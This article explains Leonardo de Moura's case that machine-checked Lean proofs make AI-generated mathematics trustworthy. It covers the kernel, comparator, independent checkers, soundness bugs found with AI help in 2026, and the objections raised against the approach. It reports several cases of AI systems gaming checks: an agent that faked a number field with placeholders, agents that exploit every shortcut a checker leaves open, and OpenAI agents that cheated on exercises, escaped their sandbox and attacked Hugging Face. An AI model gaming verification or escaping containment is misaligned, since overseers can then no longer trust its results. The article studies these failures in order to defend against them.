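# Leonardo de Moura's argument that machine-checked proofs let us trust AI-generated mathematics

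## How Lean checks a proof, and how the argument began (2013 to 2025)

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, software for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking them by machine. The small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a finished proof is valid is called the kernel. Lean's creator, the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, argues that once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, nobody needs to trust its author, human or AI. He adds that as AI writes more mathematics, this kind of checking becomes the way to tell correct results from merely plausible ones.

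De Moura has a stake in this argument. Before he started Lean in 2013, he co-created Z3, a widely used automatic solver for logical constraints. When he was interviewed for *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he was a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, and chief architect of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The nonprofit has philanthropic backing and must support itself by August 2028, according to his May 2025 talk *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025). His account of how Lean checks a proof is easy to test, because the code is open and other people have rewritten the kernel from scratch. His stake matters more for his claims about how much follows from a successful check.

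### What the kernel checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that in practice a computer does it.

Lean uses types to check proofs. In most programming languages, a type is a label such as "integer" or "text" that limits what a value can be. Lean's types can also express mathematical statements, and an object with such a type is a proof of the statement. In The Peterman Pod's *Creator of Lean*, a 2026 interview, de Moura gives the example of a record with two integers, x and y, and a third field whose type is the statement x > y. Filling in the record requires a proof that x is greater than y. Checking that proof is a form of type checking, which compilers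 for typed languages already do.

Take a claim he uses in the same interview, that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some natural number. In Lean the theorem and a proof of it can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
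```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `∃` means "there exists". Everything before the first `:= by` is the formal statement. The two `obtain` lines extract numbers k and m from the assumptions, with a = 2k and b = 2m. The last line gives k + m as the witness and proves a + b = 2(k + m) by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m, then multiplying out the right-hand side so that both sides are the same expression.

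The commands after `by` are tactics, small programs that build a proof step by step. Lean runs them and assembles a proof term, a complete formal record of the proof. Here the term is a function that takes a, b and the evidence that both are even, and returns the number k + m together with a proof of the equation. The kernel computes the type of this term by a fixed set of rules and compares it with the type that expresses the theorem. The term doesn't record where k + m came from, so the kernel does the same calculation whether a student worked it out or a language model found it on the thousandth attempt.

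A proof with the wrong witness fails. If the witness were k + m + 1 instead of k + m, the proof would need 2k + 2m to equal 2k + 2m + 2, and no valid term has that type. A simpler case is a false equation such as 2 + 2 = 5. The basic proof of an equation in Lean is reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. If somebody submits reflexivity as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel computes the left side, gets 4, cannot match it with 5 and rejects the term.

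### Why trust can stop at the kernel

Most of Lean's code doesn't have to be correct for its proof checking to be reliable. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that Lean 4, the current version, had roughly 100,000 lines when it first compiled itself, while a fast kernel takes about 5,000. The rest includes the tactics, the editor support and the elaborator, which turns what people type into proof terms. Bugs in that code can waste a user's time, but they can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. As the front page of Lean's manual explains, every tactic has to produce a term, and the kernel checks that term.

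Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the proof checker Automath in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check. The design is useful because checking a finished proof is routine, even when finding it was extremely hard.

Whether an accepted proof can be trusted still depends on the axioms it uses. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. Users can declare further axioms, including false ones. They can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean treats as an axiom that proves whatever the gap requires.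 The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on.

Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when the following theory is: ZFC, the standard set theory, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a stronger result, that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that extended set theory. Set theorists routinely work with such cardinals, so a contradiction in the logic seems a smaller worry than an error in the program that implements it.

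De Moura guards against bugs in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, by having other programs recheck its work. Lean can export a development to a file, and independently written kernels can read the file and recheck every proof. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, describes a kernel written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main, human-reviewed library of formal mathematics, but runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ kernel. Another, nanoda, is written in Rust. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, and explains the hope that a bug in one will probably be absent from the next. Kernel bugs do occur, and since version 4.35.0 a single command, `lake check`, exports a development and rechecks it (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

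### From blue ticks to comparator

How much of this a user should bother with depends on who wrote the proof. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers separate honest proofs, whose authors may blunder but are trying to prove the theorem, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. Their checks get stricter step by step:

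| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this statement, so honest bugs in tactics do no harm | The authors of all imported files, and their axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Exposes `sorry` and custom axioms anywhere in the theorem's dependencies | The honesty of those authors |
| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel and catches code that slipped in unchecked theorems | The format of the stored files, and that no import has compromised the machine or changed how Lean reads the statement |
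| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its theorem with a trusted formal statement | The sandbox, the comparator code, the kernel, the logic and the trusted statement |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is large because a Lean file is also a program, and building it can run arbitrary code. Lean's notation is also flexible enough that a file can display a famous theorem while the statement Lean checks is trivial.

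Comparator deals with both dangers, using a procedure documented on Lean's *Comparator* page. The person who wants the theorem proved writes a challenge file containing the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver returns a solution file. Comparator builds and exports each file in a sandbox, then checks that every definition used in the statement is identical in both and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it replays the solution through the official kernel and, optionally, through nanoda as well. When both kernels are used, an invalid proof passes only if both wrongly accept it.

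The Lean FRO wrote the tool for the AIMO contests, in which AI systems compete at mathematics, and its documentation describes a trick a contestant might try. A challenge might ask for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when P does, where the organisers want P to be "true" or "false". A solver could instead define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line by reflexivity, which every kernel will accept. Lean's developers therefore require an additional verifier, possibly a person, for challenges of this kind.

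An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference reserved comparator for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces and prize competitions. The developers now recommend it whenever a proof might be malicious, which by their definition includes any AI proof that nobody has reviewed. De Moura's remark to Lorica that "you need to trust only the kernel" describes the most favourable case, in which someone has already confirmed that the formal statement is the right one and the proof has been exported from the environment that built it. Someone who only glances at the blue ticks is trusting much more than the kernel.

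### The argument among mathematicians

According to Lean's manual, the project began in 2013, when de Moura was at Microsoft Research, and the first release came in June 2014. From the beginning, the aim was to combine the trust that comes from a small kernel, which other people could reimplement, with the automation of solvers like Z3. Z3 was good at finding bugs but poor at proving their absence, and de Moura (2025), in *Verifying the Future*, recalls that minor edits to a program could break the proofs about it. So he had software in mind, but mathematicians were Lean's first large group of users, and his best example comes from one of their projects.

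In November 2020 Peter Scholze, who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, challenged the Lean community to verify a theorem of his. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof but still had "some small lingering doubts", a phrase de Moura quotes in his talks, because he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Johan Commelin led the team, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. By May 2021 it had formalised the lemma that worried Scholze most, with minor corrections, including one to what he called "precisely the kind of oversight I was worried about". The team finished formalising the whole theorem in July 2022.

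De Moura is more interested in how the team worked than in the verdict. Commelin reported that he could see only two steps ahead, and the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The kernel made this possible. A contributor could state a lemma formally, leave `sorry` in place of its proof, and carry on. Someone else could supply the proof, and once the kernel accepted it, nobody had to read it or know anything about who wrote it.

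In his 2023 talk *Machine-Checked Proofs and the Rise of Formal Methods in Mathematics*, de Moura credits "trust agnostic collaboration" with finishing in months what everyone, including Scholze, had expected to take years. That description fits the doubtful lemma, which took six months, better than the whole theorem, which took twenty months. Scholze also took part in the formalisation, so the team could ask the one person who knew exactly what the theorem was supposed to mean. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a kernel can replace mutual vetting of proofs, but weaker evidence about collaboration between strangers who bring their own definitions.

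In his 2023 talk, de Moura drew a principle from this experience, that nobody should have to take a mathematical claim "on faith or authority". He told his audience "It doesn't matter who you are", because the world can build on any proof that checks. He then asked, "Do I need to trust the checker?" and answered no, because a user can export the proof and run external checkers or write a new one. He listed some existing checkers in Haskell, Scala and Rust. He repeated the question and answer almost word for word in his talks of May, June and November 2025.

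The "no" is a little too strong, because a user who rechecks a proof with three kernels still relies on at least one of them to catch an error, and on the exporter to have written out the right theorem. But a false result now needs matching mistakes in programs written by different people in different languages, which is far less likely than a bug in a single program. The 2023 list may also have overstated how many checkers Lean 4 had. Carneiro presents his checker as the first complete one for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel, so the Haskell and Scala programs most likely served Lean 3.

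AI was a small part of that talk. De Moura said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are powerful but "hallucinate". He also listed some opportunities, including autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, and assistants that produce machine-checkable proofs.

Mathematicians soon applied the trust argument to a large collaboration that included machine-generated proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports how volunteers settled 22,028,942 questions between September 2024 and April 2025. Each question was whether one simple algebraic law, such as x · y = y · x, implies another. Earlier online collaborations had relied on human moderators to review contributions, which was hopeless at this scale. The organisers instead required every contribution to be written in Lean, so that people's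 arguments and the output of automated provers went through the same check. The hardest case took several contributors several months and about 4,000 lines. The project suited the method well because all 22 million statements had the same simple form, which left little room to state one wrongly.

A month after the project reached its goal, AI had become central to de Moura's argument. In *Formalizing the Future*, a lecture at Oxford, de Moura (2025) asked how mathematicians, software developers and AI systems could work together with complete confidence in each other's contributions. In his talk of 16 May he asked the audience to imagine checking by hand an AI-generated proof as large as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The informal proof is over 200 pages long, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard estimated that a formal one would take more than a million lines on top of Mathlib. De Moura concluded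 that machine-checkable proofs are "the antidote to hallucinations".

He went further on a later slide, writing that such proofs "enable AI that does not hallucinate", which is an overstatement. A model connected to Lean can still produce nonsense. The kernel rejects invalid formal proofs, but it does not check the English that the model writes around them.

In *Lean*, a November 2025 talk at Cornell University, de Moura (2025) pointed to that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. He noted that the company Harmonic had reached gold-medal level with proofs in Lean, and that ByteDance had reached silver with Lean during the competition and gold afterwards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also reached gold, but with informal reasoning that no kernel could check.

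## The argument applied to AI-written proofs (late 2025 to mid-2026)

De Moura set out the argument most fully in *Who Watches the Provers?*, a post of 16 March 2026, and repeated parts of it in talks that spring. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, and nobody can audit the search when an AI system does it.
2. Checking a finished proof is simple.
3. A kernel is small enough for a person to inspect: nanoda has fewer than 5,000 lines.
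4. Several people have written kernels independently, so a bug in one of them need not let a false proof through the others.
5. Conclusion: once the kernels have accepted a proof, its author's identity and honesty do not matter.

De Moura had been telling mathematicians this since 2023, apart from the remark about AI search. AI makes the conclusion more useful because mathematicians can't judge a proof by its source when a language model wrote it. They tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes, but the same model may write a correct proof and then a wrong one, both in fluent prose.

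De Moura holds his own software to the same standard. He wrote "You don't need to trust me or my automation" on a slide for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a talk he gave at Stanford in May. In his February essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he adds that the company that supplies the AI should not also supply the verifier, because it would have a conflict of interest. By that standard, it matters that a nonprofit develops Lean, because de Moura's employer, Amazon, sells AI models.

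### Tests, solvers and kernels

The March post compares a kernel with an autograder, a program that marks submitted work automatically. An autograder puts every submission through the same procedure, whoever wrote it, but a student who knows its tests can write code that passes them and does little else. De Moura's essay gives an AI example, a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents. According to de Moura, the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He concedes that better tests would probably catch that trick, but a sufficiently adversarial system can learn to beat any fixed set of tests.

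A kernel leaves less room for this because it checks every step of a proof, and a proof about all natural numbers covers every one of them, whereas a test tries only some. De Moura's post draws the same contrast with code review, which depends on how carefully somebody reads, and with statistical evaluation of AI. If an evaluation finds that a model's proofs are right 99 times in 100, a mathematician holding one of them still doesn't know whether that proof is correct.

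In March, de Moura told an audience in Minnesota about a compression library that an AI had translated into Lean and verified: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem printed in his February essay guarantees that decompression restores the original data only for inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a limit the AI chose to make the proof work. De Moura points this out in the essay and expects such limits to disappear. Still, a kernel guarantees only the theorem as written, and people can easily overstate it when they summarize it.

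He says that his earlier solver, Z3, lacks the kernel's protection because its trusted base is large. As he explained to The Peterman Pod, a user can ask Z3 whether any input leads a program to a known vulnerability. If Z3 finds such an input, the user can check it by running the program. If Z3 reports that no such input exists, the user has to trust the solver's code, including its clever shortcuts. Lean's `grind` tactic, by de Moura and Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, borrows techniques from such solvers but, like every Lean tactic, has to produce a proof term for the kernel to check.

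### "An AI said so"

De Moura's second claim, from a spring 2026 slide, is that "without the verifier, 'an AI said so' is not mathematics." The slide concerns a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1000. Alexeev and Mixon (2025) resolved it in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*.

A Sidon set is a set of integers whose differences are all distinct. A perfect difference set modulo v is a set of integers whose differences give every nonzero remainder modulo v exactly once. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7, because its differences give each of the remainders 1 to 6 once. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in some finite perfect difference set. Alexeev and Mixon showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. Their proof has two cases. One is impossible for geometric reasons. In the other,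 any perfect difference set containing these five numbers must also contain 16, but then the difference 3 occurs twice, as 16 − 13 and as 4 − 1.

While preparing their paper, Alexeev and Mixon discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős first posed the problem. Nobody seemed to have noticed, and they wondered whether Hall's proof had a flaw. They weren't Lean experts, so they spent about a week getting ChatGPT to write a formal proof of Hall's result and their own. It came to more than 6,000 lines, which an ordinary laptop checked in under half a minute. ChatGPT had the most trouble with a trivial step, needing several days and 250 lines to show that if the elements of a finite set come in pairs, their number is even. Alexeev and Mixon called the formal proof "spaghetti code" but trusted it, though they wouldn't have trusted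 a ChatGPT proof in English.

So the example strongly supports the argument about checking, but it is weaker support for the line about "an AI said so", because people supplied the mathematics. Alexeev and Mixon found their counterexample without AI, wrote an ordinary proof of it, and reported that language models had not been much help with the ideas. They would still have had a paper without Lean, but not the assurance they wanted about Hall's proof.

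Alexeev and Mixon also came close to proving the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, already had a version of this conjecture, but it accidentally allowed v to be 0. Working modulo 0 means working with the integers, where every finite Sidon set does extend to an infinite perfect difference set. So the formal conjecture was true even though the real one is false, and any kernel would have accepted a correct proof of it. Alexeev and Mixon noticed the error, added the condition that v is not 0, and proved some simple facts about their definitions as a further check. De Moura allows for this problem by leaving it to people to confirm that the formal statement, which he calls the "trust anchor", means what they intended.

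A case from the end of 2025 fits his second claim better, because there the AI did find the proof. De Moura said in an interview, Gigante's *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (2026), that Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, had solved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for more than 30 years. He said the proof's correctness "was not in question" and the mathematician Terence Tao only had to check the formal statement. But that check can take real work. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a Lean forum discussion that is probably about the same proof, Kevin Buzzard first asked for an expert to confirm the statement, because there seemed to be "some issue" with DeepMind's version.

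### The million-line proof

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ greater than 0. The proof was informal, and Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a shorter version that they had verified themselves in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

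Mathematicians therefore accepted this result before anyone had a complete Lean proof. De Moura's slogan is false here unless the "verifier" can be nine experts, in which case the slogan sets no higher standard than mathematicians have always used. With Lean, mathematicians don't have to find nine experts for every AI proof, and they can also check the earlier theorems a proof relies on. The disproof relies on a deep theorem of number theory from the 1960s, whose proof Buzzard put at more than 100 pages.

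The first formalisations assumed the number theory without proving it. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean proof, roughly 33,000 lines long, that the number theory implies the counterexample. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports another proof, in 14,831 lines, that relies on the same two outside results. The team behind the shorter proof compared the statements of those results with the original papers by hand. Such proofs are useful, but readers still have to trust the outside results without a machine check.

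In another attempt, the system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) could not assume results as axioms, and Mathlib lacked most of the number theory it needed. It defined a dummy record, called that a number field, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, which, in the paper's words, "proves nothing real". The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that only a genuine number field has. This supports de Moura's argument, since meaningless intermediate definitions won't yield a proof of a target theorem that somebody else has stated in terms of real mathematics.

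The formal statement therefore has to be right. Kim Morrison posted the full result as a challenge, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, on Lean Eval, a public set of problems for AI systems. The challenge specifies ordinary Euclidean distance and warns against defining distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. The problem is easy with that definition. If half of the n points lie on a short vertical segment and half on a parallel segment one unit to the right, every point on the left is at distance 1 from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 pairs. A kernel would also have accepted a proof of that easier version.

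Boris Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced a complete formalisation on 26 June. According to Buzzard's account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million. Buzzard called some of the code "horrible". He ran the code in a sandbox in case it was malicious, and found that it did prove hard theorems of number theory from the axioms alone. De Moura had expected this to take experts months by hand.

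Nobody is going to referee 1.2 million lines, so the argument applies fully here. A reader can check the statement and leave the rest to the kernels. For Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a package for a weaker version of the theorem, the instructions are to audit just one file, which defines the unit-distance count and states the theorem using only Mathlib, and then to run comparator on the proof.

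### The evidence about kernels in March 2026

De Moura's argument depends heavily on the kernels, so he needed evidence that several are safer than one. He cited an arithmetic bug from 2022. The official kernel accepted an invalid proof that exploited the bug, but nanoda rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that rechecking is worthwhile. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The 2022 bug looks like such a case, unless people already knew about it when they ran nanoda. Even then, it would show that the two kernels had different faults, which is what de Moura's argument requires. Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, which he compares to towing a spare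 car everywhere. He prefers a design from the 1970s in which the programming language itself stops any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. This design saves memory, but it leaves no proof file for an outsider to check with a second kernel.

De Moura could also point to the Lean Kernel Arena, which in March had seven kernels and 133 tests, and to an experiment by Tristan Stérin. Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to hunt for proofs of False, each of which means that a checker can be made to accept anything. The results were:

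| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq, another proof assistant, formerly called Coq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

Stérin warned that the Rocq search had better tips from experts, so the model may have known where to look, and the results should not be read as a ranking. In Lean, the independent kernels were more fragile than the official one, but the official kernel accepted none of the three false proofs that got past them. Anyone who ran it alongside them would therefore have been safe from everything the search found. The search is weaker evidence that the official kernel is reliable on its own, since a better model or better tips might find a flaw that this search missed.

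Stérin had asked for bugs, but de Moura worries about systems that look for them unprompted, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check. He warns in his May slides that such agents "will exploit every shortcut", and he calls the kernel's soundness "essential for AI safety". As of December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to.

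De Moura sometimes claims more than this evidence can support. He told The Peterman Pod that machine-checkable proofs give "absolute assurance", and Alexeev and Mixon quote Lean's website as promising "absolute correctness". But he also told the podcast that the official kernel had not itself been verified and that having several kernels was the best safeguard. People had read the official kernel, run it on all of Mathlib and searched it for bugs. Those checks are a good reason for confidence, but under de Moura's own distinction between testing and proof, it is the kind of confidence that comes from testing.

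He also argued that an attacker would need the same bug in every kernel. But the attacker only needs one file that every kernel accepts, and that file can exploit a different bug in each. In July, a false proof got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda through two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

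## AI finds kernel bugs, and Lean responds with verified kernels (July to December 2026)

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda.

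The disproof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug behind it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to de Moura, who published a postmortem on 1 August. Until then, a reader who checked Kumar's file with both kernels, using a slightly outdated version of nanoda, would have seen both accept it.

### Two bugs in one file

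The bug in the official kernel involved nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. The type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when a family tree is defined as a name and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one. If the surrounding type had a parameter that it never used, the translation dropped the expression the user had supplied for it, and the kernel never checked that expression properly. A meaningless expression there could lead to a proof of False.

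Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same expression and rejects it. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, which is Lean code that manipulates Lean itself, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda checked what the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. In expressions that extract a field from a record, it didn't verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report. In Kumar's file, the official kernel skipped an expression that the old nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find the official kernel's bug.

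The case disproved de Moura's claim that an attacker would need the same bug in every kernel. One file could exploit two different bugs because the official kernel left a place for an attacker to put an expression meant for nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledged that the official kernel's bug worked even against comparator, and urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since the false proof had needed two distinct bugs. How much harder it is to find two bugs than one depends on whether anyone is looking for them.

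Suppose, for illustration, that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and that their errors are unrelated. An honest mistake would then get past both about once in 100 million times. But an attacker looks for proofs that exploit bugs. If an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of finding a usable bug in each kernel, it has a 25 per cent chance of finding one in both, and if a single proof can exploit both bugs, the system can "prove" any statement. A third kernel would cut the chance to 12.5 per cent, still far higher than one in 100 million.

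Shared code makes the first calculation wrong even when nobody is attacking. If half of one kernel's errors come from code that the other kernel copied, an invalid proof gets past both about once in 20,000 times, which is 5,000 times the rate found by multiplication. Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so adding it as a second checker would not have protected a user from Kumar's trick.

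Programs by different people can share errors too, because some parts of Lean's logic are easy to get wrong in similar ways. In late November, six of the 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena wrongly accepted the same invalid test proof, which also involves nested types. Judging by their names, those six come from four separate projects.

### The other bugs, and Paulson's objection

Patrick Hulin had found another, less serious soundness bug a few days before Kumar's announcement, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers explained in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) that exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already has more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator users.

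After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) describes three of them as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as a fix for a possible one. Only one of these bugs put people who used comparator without nanoda at risk. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) announced that the developers had closed three more routes to a proof of False. Selsam had reported all three using OpenAI's internal models.

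The table shows how nanoda did against the bugs that mattered most for exported proofs.

| Bug | What went wrong in the official kernel | Would nanoda have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types (July) | It skipped an expression that a definition never used | Yes, if up to date; the old version had its own bug |
| Unrecognised propositions (August) | It didn't recognise that some types could turn out to be propositions | Yes |
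| Remembered comparisons (September) | Its answer on whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | Yes, against both known exploits |
| Stuck types (September) | It should have rejected a term whose type it couldn't work out, but skipped a safeguard instead | No, it accepted the false proof too |
| Overflowing counter (September) | With at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could corrupt the kernel's own data | Yes, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

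The bug with stuck types is in one way worse than the Collatz case, because a single false proof got past both main kernels, apparently through the same mistake in each. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug, although it did have the Collatz one. This is a good reason to run more than two kernels and to choose ones that differ.

Paulson published his objection to independent kernels on 30 July, soon after the Collatz story. He said he knew of no case where one had caught a kernel's error, a claim already doubtful because of the arithmetic bug of 2022. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake Selsam's search had found by then. Paulson could reply that the AI search found those errors and nanoda only confirmed them, but for most of the bugs in the table, running nanoda would have stopped the false proof, which is what matters to a user.

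Paulson's complaint about the resources that stored proofs require is harder to dismiss, since the Arena's exported copy of Mathlib takes up 5.9 GB. He also argues that systems which store proofs tend to break because they put too much into their kernels, and compares them to a car that breaks down from towing a spare car on a trailer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones. In Isabelle and the related HOL systems, users construct these types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson says this work is "like breaking rocks", and he concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

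The Collatz bug fits his diagnosis well, but Lean can get some of the benefit without giving up stored proofs. In August, Breitner released lean-inductive-models, a tool that constructs any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones and proves that the construction obeys the expected rules. It catches both exploits that OpenAI's agent wrote for the bug involving remembered comparisons.

### Do AI systems cheat unprompted?

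In these cases people were using AI to look for bugs, or at least knew that they were publishing an exploit. De Moura also worries about AI systems that attack the kernel unprompted, and he said in March that they sometimes try. Breitner calls the concern theoretical. He says he has never seen an agent do it unasked, but has seen "publicity stunts" in which somebody made an agent look sneaky.

*LeanMarathon* and Breitner may mean different things by cheating. The dummy number field in *LeanMarathon* was an unrequested shortcut, but it didn't exploit a bug in Lean. Breitner's report is better evidence about exploits of Lean bugs, because he works on the kernel and would probably hear of one. Still, an exploit that nobody noticed would look just like a proof, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

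Agents have cheated in this way elsewhere. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how OpenAI ran agents on hacking exercises in July with the usual safeguards off. Most of the agents cheated to get the answer to their exercise, and they combined several unknown vulnerabilities to escape the test environment and attack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software, but not the test environment or Hugging Face's systems. An agent under pressure to produce a Lean proof also has an incentive to exploit software, though a weaker one.

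### A bug in the program or in the logic?

De Moura insisted that the Collatz bug was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The difference matters because programmers can fix a missing check in an hour, whereas a contradiction in the logic would make even a perfectly written kernel accept a proof of False. Nanoda supports his view because it implements the same logic and did check the expression that the official kernel skipped.

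As of 1 August, nobody had finished a machine-checked proof that Lean's logic was consistent. Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to provide one, and to prove that his kernel implements the logic correctly, but the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura noted that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. Some people worried that the theory of nested types was unsound. Breitner thought this worry was exaggerated, because the theory had always seemed plausible to him and the difficulty was in the bookkeeping.

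Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, cites Werner's 1997 translations between type theory and set theory to offer mathematicians "some reassurance" about the logic. Werner's type theory isn't exactly Lean's, so Carneiro's later model of Lean's own type theory is also needed.

Others suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send a malformed definition to the kernel. De Moura called this "misguided" because an attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. His reply is convincing, because if the kernel were safe only when the elaborator worked correctly, users would have to trust the elaborator too.

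### Proving a kernel correct

Further searches for bugs could not show that none remained. Kang and Kim explain that producing a proof and checking it is enough to show that a theorem has one, but showing that a program has no exploit requires ruling out every possible input. No finite list of failed attacks does that, but a proof about the program can. They prove that the limit on searching remains even with a cleverer AI attacker, which finds more of the exploits that exist but can still find none when there is one.

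Breitner tried to get one by asking Claude, on 30 July, to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. Whenever the program found two expressions equal, it would also prove that they stood for the same set. Whenever it computed an expression's type, it would prove that the corresponding object belonged to the corresponding set. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned the project, which had produced lean-inductive-models as a by-product.

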